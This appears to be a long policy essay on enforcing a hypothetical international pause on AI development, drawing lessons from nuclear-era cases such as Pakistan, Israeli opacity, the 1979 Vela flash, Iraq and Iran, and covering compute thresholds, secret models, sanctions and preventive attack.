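A government that learns of a secret programme often cannot prove it to others without revealing how it found out. Suppose it has tapped the phone of an engineer at a hidden plant. Publishing the recording may convince other governments, but the engineer will then stop using that phone. The government can protect its source by publishing only its conclusion, but fewer people will believe it.

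Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that fears of this kind stop states from revealing violations they would like to expose. An international body that can keep secrets can help, because states can privately give it evidence to analyse and act on. Carnegie and Carson tested this argument with new data on intelligence that states gave to the International Atomic Energy Agency and an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

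The rise in sharing is consistent with Carnegie and Carson's argument. The fall in suspected facilities is harder to interpret. It could mean that fewer states were cheating or that cheats were hiding their facilities better, since outsiders can suspect only the facilities they have some evidence about. Carnegie and Carson also acknowledge that states with good intelligence gain a quiet influence over the agency, and that outsiders see less of the evidence behind its decisions.

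A government may also stay quiet to protect the agreement itself. In a companion paper, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations shows everyone how common cheating is and makes the cheat look more threatening to its neighbours. Both could tempt other states to cheat.

A government can simply deny an accusation if the accuser doesn't disclose the evidence, as Pakistan's did in 1987. When the American official raised the 90 per cent enrichment with Zia, he referred only to "information". Zia laughed off the charge and said the United States would have to accept his word. Leaking part of the evidence may not work much better. In 2012 the Associated Press published a document that supposedly showed Iranian work on a bomb. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2012) accepted that Iran had done such work, but said the document didn't support the claim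 any further because nobody knew enough about the document.

The Pervez case had no such difficulty. In open court, prosecutors played recordings made by undercover agents and showed the jury his notebooks, one of which mentioned a "procurement manager for nuclear plant". The State Department's own intelligence bureau concluded that the smuggling network depended on the Pakistani government's approval, protection and money. Reagan continued aid to Pakistan anyway. Better ways of sharing secrets would help a government that wants to punish a violation but lacks allies. They would do little where the government has decided that punishment would harm its other interests too much.

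### What an AI sanctions law could name

A law to enforce a pause on AI would need its own trigger. The obvious candidate is a compute threshold, because it is a single number. In January 2025 the US government issued an export rule that would have controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It announced in May that it was scrapping the rule. An American developer knows how much computation it has used, but someone would have to estimate the amount for a secret foreign training run.

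Suppose intelligence officers learn that a site trained a model on 100,000 H100s. They believe that the run lasted between 20 and 40 days and that the chips achieved between 30 and 50 per cent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The low estimate is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 20 × 86,400 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations,

and the high estimate is about 1.7 × 10²⁶. With a limit of 10²⁶, a president could honestly find either that the state had crossed it or that the evidence was insufficient. An ally whose help the president needed in some other dispute would probably get the benefit of the doubt, as Pakistan did in 1987.

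One remedy is to have the number create a presumption that can be rebutted. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as highly capable unless its developer can show otherwise. A sanctions law could likewise presume a violation if a state ran a large undeclared site, and let the state open its records to disprove it. This would put the burden of proof on the suspected state, whereas the Pressler amendment put it on a president who wanted to continue the aid. It might be unfair to a state that had an innocent reason for secrecy, such as military work that the pause allowed.

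A law could instead base sanctions on a capability. The Glenn amendment is a precedent, because it applies to a state that "receives" a nuclear device as well as to one that detonates one, so the president does not have to establish who built it. A law against possessing an undeclared model above a stated level of ability would likewise not require a finding about how the state got it. States would first have to declare the models they already had when the pause began.

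Someone would also have to test the model, and could do so only if its owner released it or let others use it. Such a law would therefore reward secrecy even more than the Glenn amendment did, because the owner of an AI model would give up very little by hiding it, whereas Pakistan's generals gave up some confidence in their weapons by not testing them.

A refusal would be the trigger with the clearest evidence. An agreement could require each member to file an annual declaration or to admit inspectors by a fixed date, and a law could impose sanctions on a member that did not. Everyone would know which state had refused and when, without secret sources. A refusal does not prove cheating, as Baliga and Sjöström showed with their model, so the law would have to punish the refusal itself. That seems fair to a state that had promised access, but a holdout would have made no such promise.

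Legislators would also have to choose who makes the finding and how sure that person or body must be. Solarz's standard was "more likely than not", which means a probability above 50 per cent. In the earlier example of two allies watching a rival, an alarm from one ally would not meet this standard (43 per cent), but alarms from both would (69 per cent). A lower standard would be easier to defend for sanctions than for resuming AI training, because a government can lift sanctions if it turns out to be wrong.

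### American accusations against Chinese developers

The United States penalises some AI developers on a much lower standard. The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. A government committee can add a company if it has reasonable cause to believe the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a developer in Beijing, for helping to modernise China's military. The public notice gave a short reason and no evidence, and Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. A year later Zhipu went public in Hong Kong. The finding was easy to make, but nobody outside the American government could check it, so other countries had little reason to act on it.

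The accusations against DeepSeek have been more specific. In April 2025 a House of Representatives committee on China said it was highly likely that DeepSeek had unlawfully distilled American models, and that the company appeared to use restricted chips. In June an unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to get such chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used H800s it bought legally. In February 2026 another unnamed official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow China to buy. The official would not say how the government knew.

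The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It based the accusation on its own usage records, which outsiders could not examine. Anthropic also competes with all three companies.

The public evidence for these claims is fairly weak. Most traces of distillation are on the accusing company's servers. Outsiders can't reliably tell from a finished model which chips trained it, so the Blackwell claim rests on intelligence that the US government has not published. The claims may well be true, but neither a committee report nor an anonymous briefing imposes a penalty, and no American law required the president to act on them the way the Glenn amendment required Clinton to act.

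Commercial interests have also worked against export restrictions, as they did with wheat sales to Pakistan. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H800, to approved customers in China, with the American government taking a quarter of the revenue.

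## Tolerating a capability nobody has to acknowledge

The United States has never punished Israel for building nuclear weapons, and neither government officially acknowledges that the weapons exist. Their arrangement grew out of an argument over the word "introduce". From 1965 Israel promised not to be the first country to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East, and in 1968 American officials tried to establish what that promise meant.

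### What "introduce" meant

Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defence, was then negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets with Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington. In the records that Burr and Cohen (2014) published, Rabin said that, in his personal view, a country introduced nuclear weapons when it tested one or publicly acknowledged having one. Warnke argued that a country introduced them as soon as it had all the physical parts. Rabin's definition would let Israel stockpile untested, unacknowledged bombs without breaking its promise not to introduce nuclear weapons. President Johnson told Warnke to drop the point, and in the letters that completed the sale each government reserved its own interpretation.

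Warnke tried again in February 1969 under the new president, Richard Nixon. He told his superiors that the Israeli programme was the most dangerous development in an already dangerous region, and recommended pressing Israel hard, starting with an approach from the president. The State and Defense departments agreed that Israel should sign the NPT and stop work on weapons, but disagreed on how hard to push. On 14 July David Packard, the deputy secretary of defence, warned that doing nothing "would involve us in a conspiracy with Israel".

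In his memo of 19 July, *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'*, Kissinger (1969) called public knowledge of Israeli nuclear weapons almost as dangerous as possession. He reasoned that the United States could not control the Israeli programme and might not want to try, and that Israel might already have weapons. Washington might only be able to persuade Israel to keep them secret, but he thought that would be enough because the international consequences would begin only when the programme became public knowledge.

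He also set out the case against this. The United States would be complicit, because it would deliver the jets while knowingly ignoring what Israel had. Israel could also let the world know "indirectly but unmistakably" without breaking any promise. At this stage Kissinger still hoped for more than secrecy, and thought the jets might persuade Israel to sign the NPT and accept Warnke's definition.

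In late July Packard and Elliot Richardson, an under secretary of state, asked Rabin to assure them that not introducing weapons meant not possessing them. They had little leverage, because Secretary of State William Rogers did not want to make an explicit threat and Nixon was reluctant to withhold the jets.

Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, alone on 26 September 1969. Burr and Cohen believe that neither country's archives hold a record of what the two leaders agreed. Historians have had to reconstruct the bargain from the documents around it and from how both governments behaved afterwards. Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, says that Israel committed not to test, not to advertise its capability and not to threaten anybody, and that in return the United States would stop pressing it.

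### Opacity

The political scientists Avner Cohen and Benjamin Frankel called this posture opacity. A state is opaque when others believe it has a capability that it neither demonstrates nor acknowledges. Israel has never claimed to be a nuclear power or made an explicit nuclear threat, and its censors require the Israeli press to attribute any mention of the weapons to "foreign sources". Saddam Hussein's posture in the 1990s was different because other governments did not know whether he was armed.

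Israel's policy of nuclear opacity has survived a great deal of publicity. In February 1980 the American network CBS reported that Israel had dozens of atomic bombs. The Israeli authorities withdrew the reporter's press credentials, and the US embassy summed up most Israelis' reaction as "so what else is new". In October 1986 the London *Sunday Times* published the account of Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, which led to estimates of 100 to 200 weapons. Israel imprisoned him but still did not acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

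Kissinger was only partly right about public knowledge. After 1986 anyone who read a newspaper could know about the Israeli arsenal, but the bargain held. An official admission would probably have mattered more, because other governments would have had to respond to it, whereas they could treat even a convincing newspaper report as unconfirmed.

### The bargains of 1981

Many writers have treated the Israeli arrangement as a special favour. Geronik (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, suggests that ignoring Israel's nuclear weapons allowed the United States to promise it protection without signing a formal defence pact. He writes that American law requires sanctions on any country that joins the "Nuclear Club". The Glenn amendment is narrower, since a state that builds its own device but doesn't test it can avoid its sanctions.

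The historian Or Rabinowitz argues in *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (2014) that Israel was no exception, because the Reagan administration made similar deals with South Africa and Pakistan in 1981. The South African deal was the looser of the two because it did not rule out a test. According to Rabinowitz, in *Advance Warning*, the foreign minister, Pik Botha, assured Reagan on 15 May 1981 that South Africa would not test without notifying Washington first, which would have given the Americans time to object.

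American officials had more reason to fear an early test in Pakistan. In early summer 1981 State Department analysts thought Pakistan "probably capable of producing a workable device", although its enrichment plant was unlikely to produce enough material for a test before 1983, as the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports. In June the US arms control agency thought the chances of dissuading Pakistan were fading, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1981). The administration was still about to resume aid. *Secretary of State Alexander Haig to Senator Mark Hatfield (R-Or)* (Haig, 1981), a letter of 21 November, said that a test would "in all probability" end the aid. Pakistan could infer that it might keep both its programme and its aid as long as it did not test.

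Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, use declassified documents and interviews to dispute the idea that Washington ignored these nuclear programs. They find that in all three cases the United States first tried to stop the state from getting the bomb. When that failed, it bargained to prevent nuclear tests, public declarations, the conversion of devices into usable weapons, or the transfer of nuclear material to other states.

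Their reviewers accepted much, but not all, of this. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), Julia Macdonald suspects that the United States would have gone further, for instance by making the Phantom sale depend on Israel's signing the NPT, if the three countries had been less useful to it. Hal Brands quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying of American objections to Pakistan's programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

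The events of 1969 support both sides. Senior officials plainly cared about the Israeli bomb and asked for more than silence, but Nixon refused to use the one form of pressure that might have worked, so they could get only a promise of silence. In Pakistan's case, "looking away" is almost too mild, since senior officials under Reagan helped obscure its nuclear activities so that the aid could continue.

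### The flash of 22 September 1979

A bargain that allows everything except a test comes under strain if somebody may have tested. Early on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded what looked like a nuclear explosion somewhere around the southern tip of Africa.

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere flashes twice. The fireball is very bright for an instant, then the shock wave around it blocks much of the light. As the shock wave cools and clears, the fireball becomes visible again for longer. Vela 6911 carried two light sensors to detect this pattern from about 108,000 kilometres up. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) recounts that Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, and that later evidence had confirmed a nuclear explosion every time. The two sensors were not equally sensitive, but the ratio between their readings should have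 been about the same as in earlier explosions. This time, the ratio was different for the second flash. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life.

The CIA asked three experienced government scientists to review the signal. By 10 October they had concluded that it was consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere with a yield of 1.5 to 2 kilotons, although they noted the mismatch. One of them, Richard Garwin, who had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, wrote eight days later that he would bet two to one on a nuclear explosion. He also proposed that a larger group of sceptical experts check whether a combination of natural events could have produced the readings. Burr and Cohen published his letter in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (2016).

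After the story leaked in late October, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. In May 1980 they reported that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. They thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors. Garwin sat on this panel too and signed its report, and nobody has established why he changed his mind. Another member, Wolfgang Panofsky, later called the conclusion a "scotch verdict", meaning the case for a test was not proven.

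Scientists at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories disagreed with the panel, as did the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Researchers at SRI International calculated that the two-meteoroid scenarios would produce such a signal once in a billion years. The DIA, building on their work, put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused it at less than one in a hundred billion. These numbers count against particular meteoroid theories, but they do not give the probability of a bomb, because the ageing satellite could have produced a false signal in some other way. The SRI researchers also said they had lacked time to examine other kinds of meteoroid event.

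Physical evidence could have settled the matter, but aircraft that sampled the air found no debris. New Zealand scientists reported fresh fission products in rainwater, then withdrew the claim because their sample was contaminated. But sheep slaughtered near Melbourne that autumn had abnormal levels of iodine-131, a short-lived product of fission, in their thyroid glands. They had grazed where rain fell four or five days after the flash. The White House learned of this only in December 1980, and the DIA still had to rule out a nearby industrial or pharmaceutical source.

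The acoustic evidence may be the most important. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater recordings and traced a signal to shallow water near the Prince Edward Islands, which South Africa controls. Jack Varona, a senior DIA official, told the State Department in June 1980 that such signals were "unique to nuclear shots in a maritime environment". The Ruina panel did not have all of this data, and Varona called its report a whitewash. But British officials had said in October 1979 that acoustic evidence from Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, was negative. Outside scientists also could not check the laboratory's report, because the US government had not released it by 2016.

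On 22 September, President Carter wrote in his diary that the flash was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". On 27 February 1980, after the Ruina panel had reached its tentative conclusions, he recorded a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested, but his government never said so. Burr and Cohen think there was a test, most likely an Israeli one, though they describe the debate as open.

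Confirming a test would have created serious political problems for Carter. The Glenn amendment as it stood in 1979 would have required him to cut off aid to the tester or openly waive the penalty. If Israel was the tester, he would have faced that choice six months after it signed a peace treaty with Egypt at the White House. An explosion in the atmosphere would also have broken the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. If South Africa was the tester, African governments would have demanded broad sanctions while Britain and the United States were trying to negotiate settlements in Rhodesia and Namibia. In January 1980, after receiving the panel's tentative finding, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reopened nuclear talks with South Africa.

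None of this proves that the scientists distorted their findings, since the mismatch was real and no debris was found. Political influence is clearer in how much certainty officials wanted before acting. On 10 October 1979 Lewis Macfarlane, a State Department official, drafted a paper on options for responding, which implied that a chance of technical malfunction "even, say in the 15-30 percent range" would make a big difference. On that reasoning, a government could decline to act on a test that it thought 70 to 85 per cent likely. Representative Solarz later wanted the president to act on smuggling by Pakistan if it was more than 50 per cent likely.

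No one had good evidence of who was responsible, either. Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for nonproliferation, told a congressional committee that the evidence against Israel was equal to the evidence against South Africa, "i.e., none". If Israel did test, it broke the central term of the 1969 bargain without being punished.

### When publicity weakens a rule

Carter had his own reasons to avoid a finding. A government might also keep quiet to preserve the rule. Carnegie and Carson argue that publicizing violations can tempt other states to cheat, partly because states that learn how common cheating is expect less disgrace if they cheat too.

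In Carnegie and Carson's model, one state may break a rule, an enforcer detects it, and a third state sees only what the enforcer reveals. If the enforcer can punish severely enough to make the violator stop, it should publicise the violation. If it cannot, publicity won't stop the violator and may lead the third state to break the rule too, so the enforcer does better to hide what it knows. Carnegie and Carson find that American leaders behaved this way over nuclear weapons.

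A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how the enforcer's choice depends on the chance that publicity works. Suppose the enforcer loses 1 unit for each violator, publicity has a 10 per cent chance of making the violator stop, and if it fails, there is a 50 per cent chance that a neighbour also violates. The expected loss is then 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 with publicity and 1 with successful concealment. If publicity had a 40 per cent chance of success, the expected loss would fall to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the enforcer should publicise the violation.

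Concealment can also fail. If the chance of reversing the violation is 10 per cent, hiding it is better only when the chance of a leak is below 70 per cent. Hiding it might be reasonable when the evidence is an engineer's report that two officials have read, but would be a poor choice when it is a large data centre that anyone can see in satellite images.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that concealment can also undermine confidence in enforcement. This would be serious in an AI pause, where members would rely on monitors' silence as evidence of compliance. In the earlier example, monitors who caught 90 per cent of cheats reduced a government's suspicion from 20 to 2.4 per cent after a year without reported violations. If that government believed the monitors hid half of what they found, the same silence would reduce its suspicion only to about 12 per cent.

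### Not testing and not releasing

The nuclear bargains worked as well as they did partly because others could check the promise not to test. The United States could detect a Pakistani test of several kilotons without inspectors. Pakistan's record suggests that this mattered. General Zia's promise to limit enrichment, which outsiders could not easily verify, apparently lasted only a few years. Pakistan kept its promise not to test for longer, until 1998, after India had tested. It also had its own reasons to wait, including American aid.

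Not testing also held back weapons development. A full-yield test is the last step in developing a weapon. Cohen writes that Levi Eshkol, Israel's prime minister from 1963 to 1969, forbade such a test so that the pledge on "introducing" weapons would remain credible. A simple design may work without a test, as the Hiroshima bomb did, but a country has less reason to trust a complicated design it hasn't tested.

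It is unclear how much the ban on testing restrained Israel. Vanunu's evidence suggested that it could make boosted weapons, which use a little fusion fuel to increase the yield of a fission bomb, and possibly hydrogen bombs. If Israel got that far without testing, the ban limited its weapons less than Washington may have hoped, but a test in 1979 may have helped it, which would have broken the ban.

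Under a pause on AI, the nearest equivalent would be a promise not to release a model above the limit. Outsiders could check this easily, since a release is public by definition. It would also spare other governments a public event that their voters might expect them to respond to. But it would barely limit the owner, since developers can test and improve a model without releasing it. A government could use an unreleased model to search foreign computer systems for weaknesses, read intercepted messages or help design the next model. A secret model would be useful to its owner even if nobody else suspected that it existed, unlike Israel's bombs, which are useful mainly because others believe they exist.

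A state with a secret model might prefer complete secrecy to opacity. Opacity suits a state that wants to deter others, but if the state wanted the model as a research tool, it would gain little from rumours about it, and they might attract an inspection or a sabotage attempt.

A developer that keeps a model secret cannot sell it or learn about faults that customers would have found. The 100,000-chip site in the earlier example would cost about $4.3 billion, which a company would normally expect to earn back from customers. An open holdout that agreed not to release its models would give up revenue and users, so its promise would be a concession. A covert defector would give up much less, because it could not have sold the forbidden model without exposing itself. It could also recover some of the value by using the secret model to train a weaker one within the limit and selling that.

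The other promises that Washington sought from its nuclear partners also have rough equivalents for AI. A state might agree not to use its model for military purposes or pass the weights to others. These promises would limit the danger far more than a promise not to release the model, but outsiders could seldom tell whether the state was keeping them. A government that tolerated a secret model in exchange for silence could therefore check that the owner stayed silent, but would have to trust it on the promises that mattered most.

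### Who would tolerate whom

In the nuclear cases, Washington tolerated the bomb in friendly countries. The Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* attributes American attitudes towards states that already had the bomb mainly to whether a regime supported American interests and whether it might conceivably attack the United States. Israel, South Africa and Pakistan were all aligned with Washington during the Cold War. An AI power might similarly tolerate a secret model in an allied country, especially if it expected to share the results and the ally depended on it for chips. Like Pakistan's leaders, the ally would then have something to lose by acknowledging the model.

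The power's main rival would gain nothing from protecting the ally's secret, and could publish what it knew about the model to embarrass both. The model can therefore go unacknowledged only while everyone with good evidence of it prefers silence. In August 1977 the Soviet Union detected what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and the United States confirmed the finding. Under diplomatic pressure, South Africa denied any plan to test. A month later, after Israel had declined to describe its nuclear dealings with South Africa, Gerard Smith warned that if Washington let the matter drop, enemies could one day charge it with "indirect complicity".

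Two rivals might still tolerate some cheating by each other, but only if each thought that the other's secret work was too small to decide the race and that an open race would be worse. As in the earlier calculation, the more each stood to lose from the other's cheating, the less suspicion it could tolerate. A leader could therefore be patient with a country two years behind, but much less patient with one six months behind and catching up. Its patience would also have to be provisional, because a secret programme can grow.

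Some governments would tolerate a secret model only because they could do nothing about it. *Roundtable on Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* (Gavin, Kampani and colleagues, 2015) observes that during the Cold War the United States had little leverage over India, which was neither its ally nor its adversary. According to the Wilson Center, North Korea stood to gain more from defiance than from negotiation. A country in either position could release its model whenever it chose, and the states that had kept quiet would then have to decide in public what to do.

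## Matching or attacking a suspected defector

A government that will not tolerate a rival's programme and expects little from sanctions can abandon its own restraint or use force. A government matches defection when it drops a limit because another party has dropped it, or because it believes the other party has. Pakistan matched an Indian nuclear test that seismic stations around the world had recorded. Other governments have raced against programmes that barely existed, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq had given up more than a decade earlier.

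### Seventeen days in May 1998

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May. In between, President Clinton sent Strobe Talbott, his deputy secretary of state, to Islamabad and said publicly that holding back "would be a great act of statesmanship and restraint" by Pakistan. The Congressional Research Service could not establish what Talbott had to offer. The most frequently mentioned incentive was a settlement over Pakistan's undelivered F-16s. Nawaz Sharif claimed years later that Clinton had also offered $5 billion.

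Not responding to India's tests would have badly hurt Sharif politically at home, and India added to the pressure. A week after the first tests, India's home minister, L. K. Advani, told Pakistan to recognise that the tests had changed the situation in Kashmir. The night before its own tests, Pakistan summoned India's envoy and said it had credible information that India was about to attack Pakistani nuclear sites. India denied this, and no attack came.

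Pakistan also had its own reasons to test. According to the Congressional Research Service, it may have wanted to reassure itself that its weapons worked and to convince India that they were real. Its leaders knew that they had the most to lose from testing first, and may have hoped that other governments would be more forgiving of the country that tested second. But the United States imposed the same sanctions on both.

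Pakistan had been working on a bomb for 26 years when Sharif told the nation on 28 May 1998, "We have settled the account." In January 1972, a few weeks after Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India, its leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists and told them to build a bomb. India's first test came more than two years later, in 1974, and made the work more urgent. The speed of Pakistan's 1998 reply and the number of tests it claimed also suggest that it had prepared long before. It had known since at least late 1995 that India's scientists could test soon after getting permission.

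India's tests therefore explain when Pakistan displayed its nuclear capability much better than they explain why Pakistan had it. On the day Pakistan tested, India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, claimed that Pakistan had "forced us to take the path of nuclear deterrence". The two governments could argue about who had started the rivalry, but it was clear that India had tested first.

### The German bomb

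In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous winter, and many physicists who had fled to Britain and America feared that their former colleagues were ahead. In June 1942 the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer. Germany did not go on to mount an industrial effort to build a bomb, and its physicists never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. In the summer of 1942 the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people at its peak.

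In November 1944, an American intelligence team captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. The team's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. By then the United States had been racing to build its own for more than two years. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project around the end of the year because its original purpose was gone, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

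Racing to build the bomb was reasonable in 1942. A German monopoly on it might have lost the Allies the war, so even a small chance of one was above any sensible departure threshold. But the Allies did not stop when they learned that Germany was not close to a bomb, because the project had other purposes by then, including the war against Japan.

A government that matches a suspected defection is sometimes right. Early in 1942 a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already reported similar work in Britain, and that autumn Stalin approved a small programme. The absence of papers was informative because physicists had published so many before. If a leading AI laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, that might be a similar clue, though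 companies already withhold a lot of research for commercial reasons.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In 1972 the Soviet Union joined the United States and others in a treaty banning them. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from diseases such as anthrax and smallpox.

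Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoirs that he and his colleagues took it for granted that the Americans had also secretly continued their programme. He changed his mind in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's decision, when he visited former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation and found nothing in use. The United States may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a continuing programme.

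It is unclear how far this belief drove the Soviet programme. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it was convenient for its weapons scientists to believe in a secret American programme. The belief probably did more to justify the work, and to quiet doubts among people like Alibek, than to start it.

### An order to test "on an equal basis"

President Trump announced on 30 October 2025 that he had ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He told reporters that this was appropriate because everyone else seemed to be testing, according to Euronews' *بعد ثلاثة عقود.. الولايات المتحدة تستأنف اختبار الأسلحة النووية بأمر من ترامب* (2025).

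It was unclear what President Trump believed other countries were doing. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that he had given the testing order to the Department of War, although the Department of Energy tests warheads, which it does in many ways. Some people thought he meant nuclear explosions and others missiles. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment read the order as a response to Russia's recent trials of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo, neither of which involved a nuclear explosion. A few days later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. President Putin nevertheless told his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests, even though American officials had not yet agreed how to interpret Trump's order.

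In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official who presented the seismic evidence about Lop Nur, interpreted the order more narrowly. He said that an equal basis "presumes a response to a prior standard" (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). He took that standard from the small secret tests that the United States attributes to China and Russia. He ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere but said that the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage".

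The public network cannot reliably detect tests at such low yields. If other states have been conducting them and the United States did the same, its test might also fall below the network's threshold. Other governments would then have to take Washington's word for the yield, just as Washington is asking them to take its word about China's.

*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that by early October 2026 the United States had announced no nuclear explosion, and the administration was pushing for China and the United States to visit each other's nuclear sites. Euronews cites a Congressional Research Service estimate that the United States would need 24 to 36 months to test after a presidential order, which would put a test in late 2027 at the earliest.

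Matching might also help the other side more. The experts interviewed for *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so China probably has more to learn from another one.

### Why states attack without proof

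A government can try to destroy a rival's programme instead of matching it. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine when this happens. In their model, a state decides whether to arm, and its rival can attack before the new weapons are ready. If the rival can see the decision perfectly and would lose more from the weapons than from a war, its threat to attack is credible, so the state does not arm and there is no war. If the rival would lose more from a war, the threat is not credible, and the state arms without being attacked.

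War on suspicion becomes possible when the rival may fail to detect the programme. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a state loses 3 by arming secretly, gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 10 if it is attacked, whether or not it has armed. Its rival loses 12 if the state succeeds and 3 if the rival attacks. The rival has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a programme, never gets a false alarm and always attacks when it detects one.

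If the rival never attacked without evidence, the state could expect to gain

(0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 10) − 3 = 1

by arming, so it would try. But if the state always tried, the rival would do better to attack even when it had found nothing, and then arming would not pay. The game settles only when both act unpredictably. The state arms about 32 per cent of the time. A rival that has found nothing then puts the chance of a hidden programme at exactly 25 per cent. Waiting costs it 0.25 × 12 = 3 on average, the same as attacking, and it attacks a quarter of the time. Three out of four of these attacks hit a state that was not arming.

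Better detection would prevent both the arming and the attacks. If the rival caught more than 35 per cent of secret programmes, arming would not be worth the risk, and the rival would have no reason to attack without evidence.

If attacking reduced the rival's payoff by 1.5 instead of 3, the rival would be willing to attack at a suspicion of 12.5 per cent. The state would arm only 17 per cent of the time, but the rival would still attack in a quarter of the cases where it had found nothing, and seven out of eight of those attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach the same general conclusion that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

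### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq as their example. In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had already argued against waiting for proof: "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud."

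Inspectors returned to Iraq that November. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and less than two weeks later the United States invaded. In autumn 2004 an American-led survey team reported that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

The case partly fits the model, because American officials expected a short, cheap war and so needed only a modest suspicion to attack. A few months of inspections that found nothing did not reduce that suspicion enough to stop them. But in the model, a government attacks only to stop its opponent from arming. President Bush's administration also had other reasons to remove Saddam Hussein, and it presented its evidence to the public as much stronger than it was. Its response to ElBaradei's report suggests that better evidence of Iraq's innocence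 might not have prevented the war.

### Iran since 2025

Governments knew much more about Iran. The International Atomic Energy Agency later estimated that when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 22 June American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites, including Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain.

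The doubt was about Iran's intentions. The American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israel said it had new intelligence that Iranian scientists were working on bomb components. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. No public evidence has since settled whether Iran had decided to build one.

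The attacks damaged the plants but made Iran harder to monitor. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, starting a wider war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. When they planned that attack, outsiders had less reliable information about the uranium than before the first attacks.

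An attack on a data centre could have a similar effect. Bombs would destroy the chips there, but copies of the model's weights might survive in another building. The attacked state would then have strong reason to expel inspectors and spread its remaining chips across smaller, less visible sites.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that a preventive war over AI that matches people at most tasks is unlikely. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on such AI than to stop another state from gaining one. If they are right, a country that fell behind during a pause and secretly tried to catch up would be in more danger of attack than the leader.

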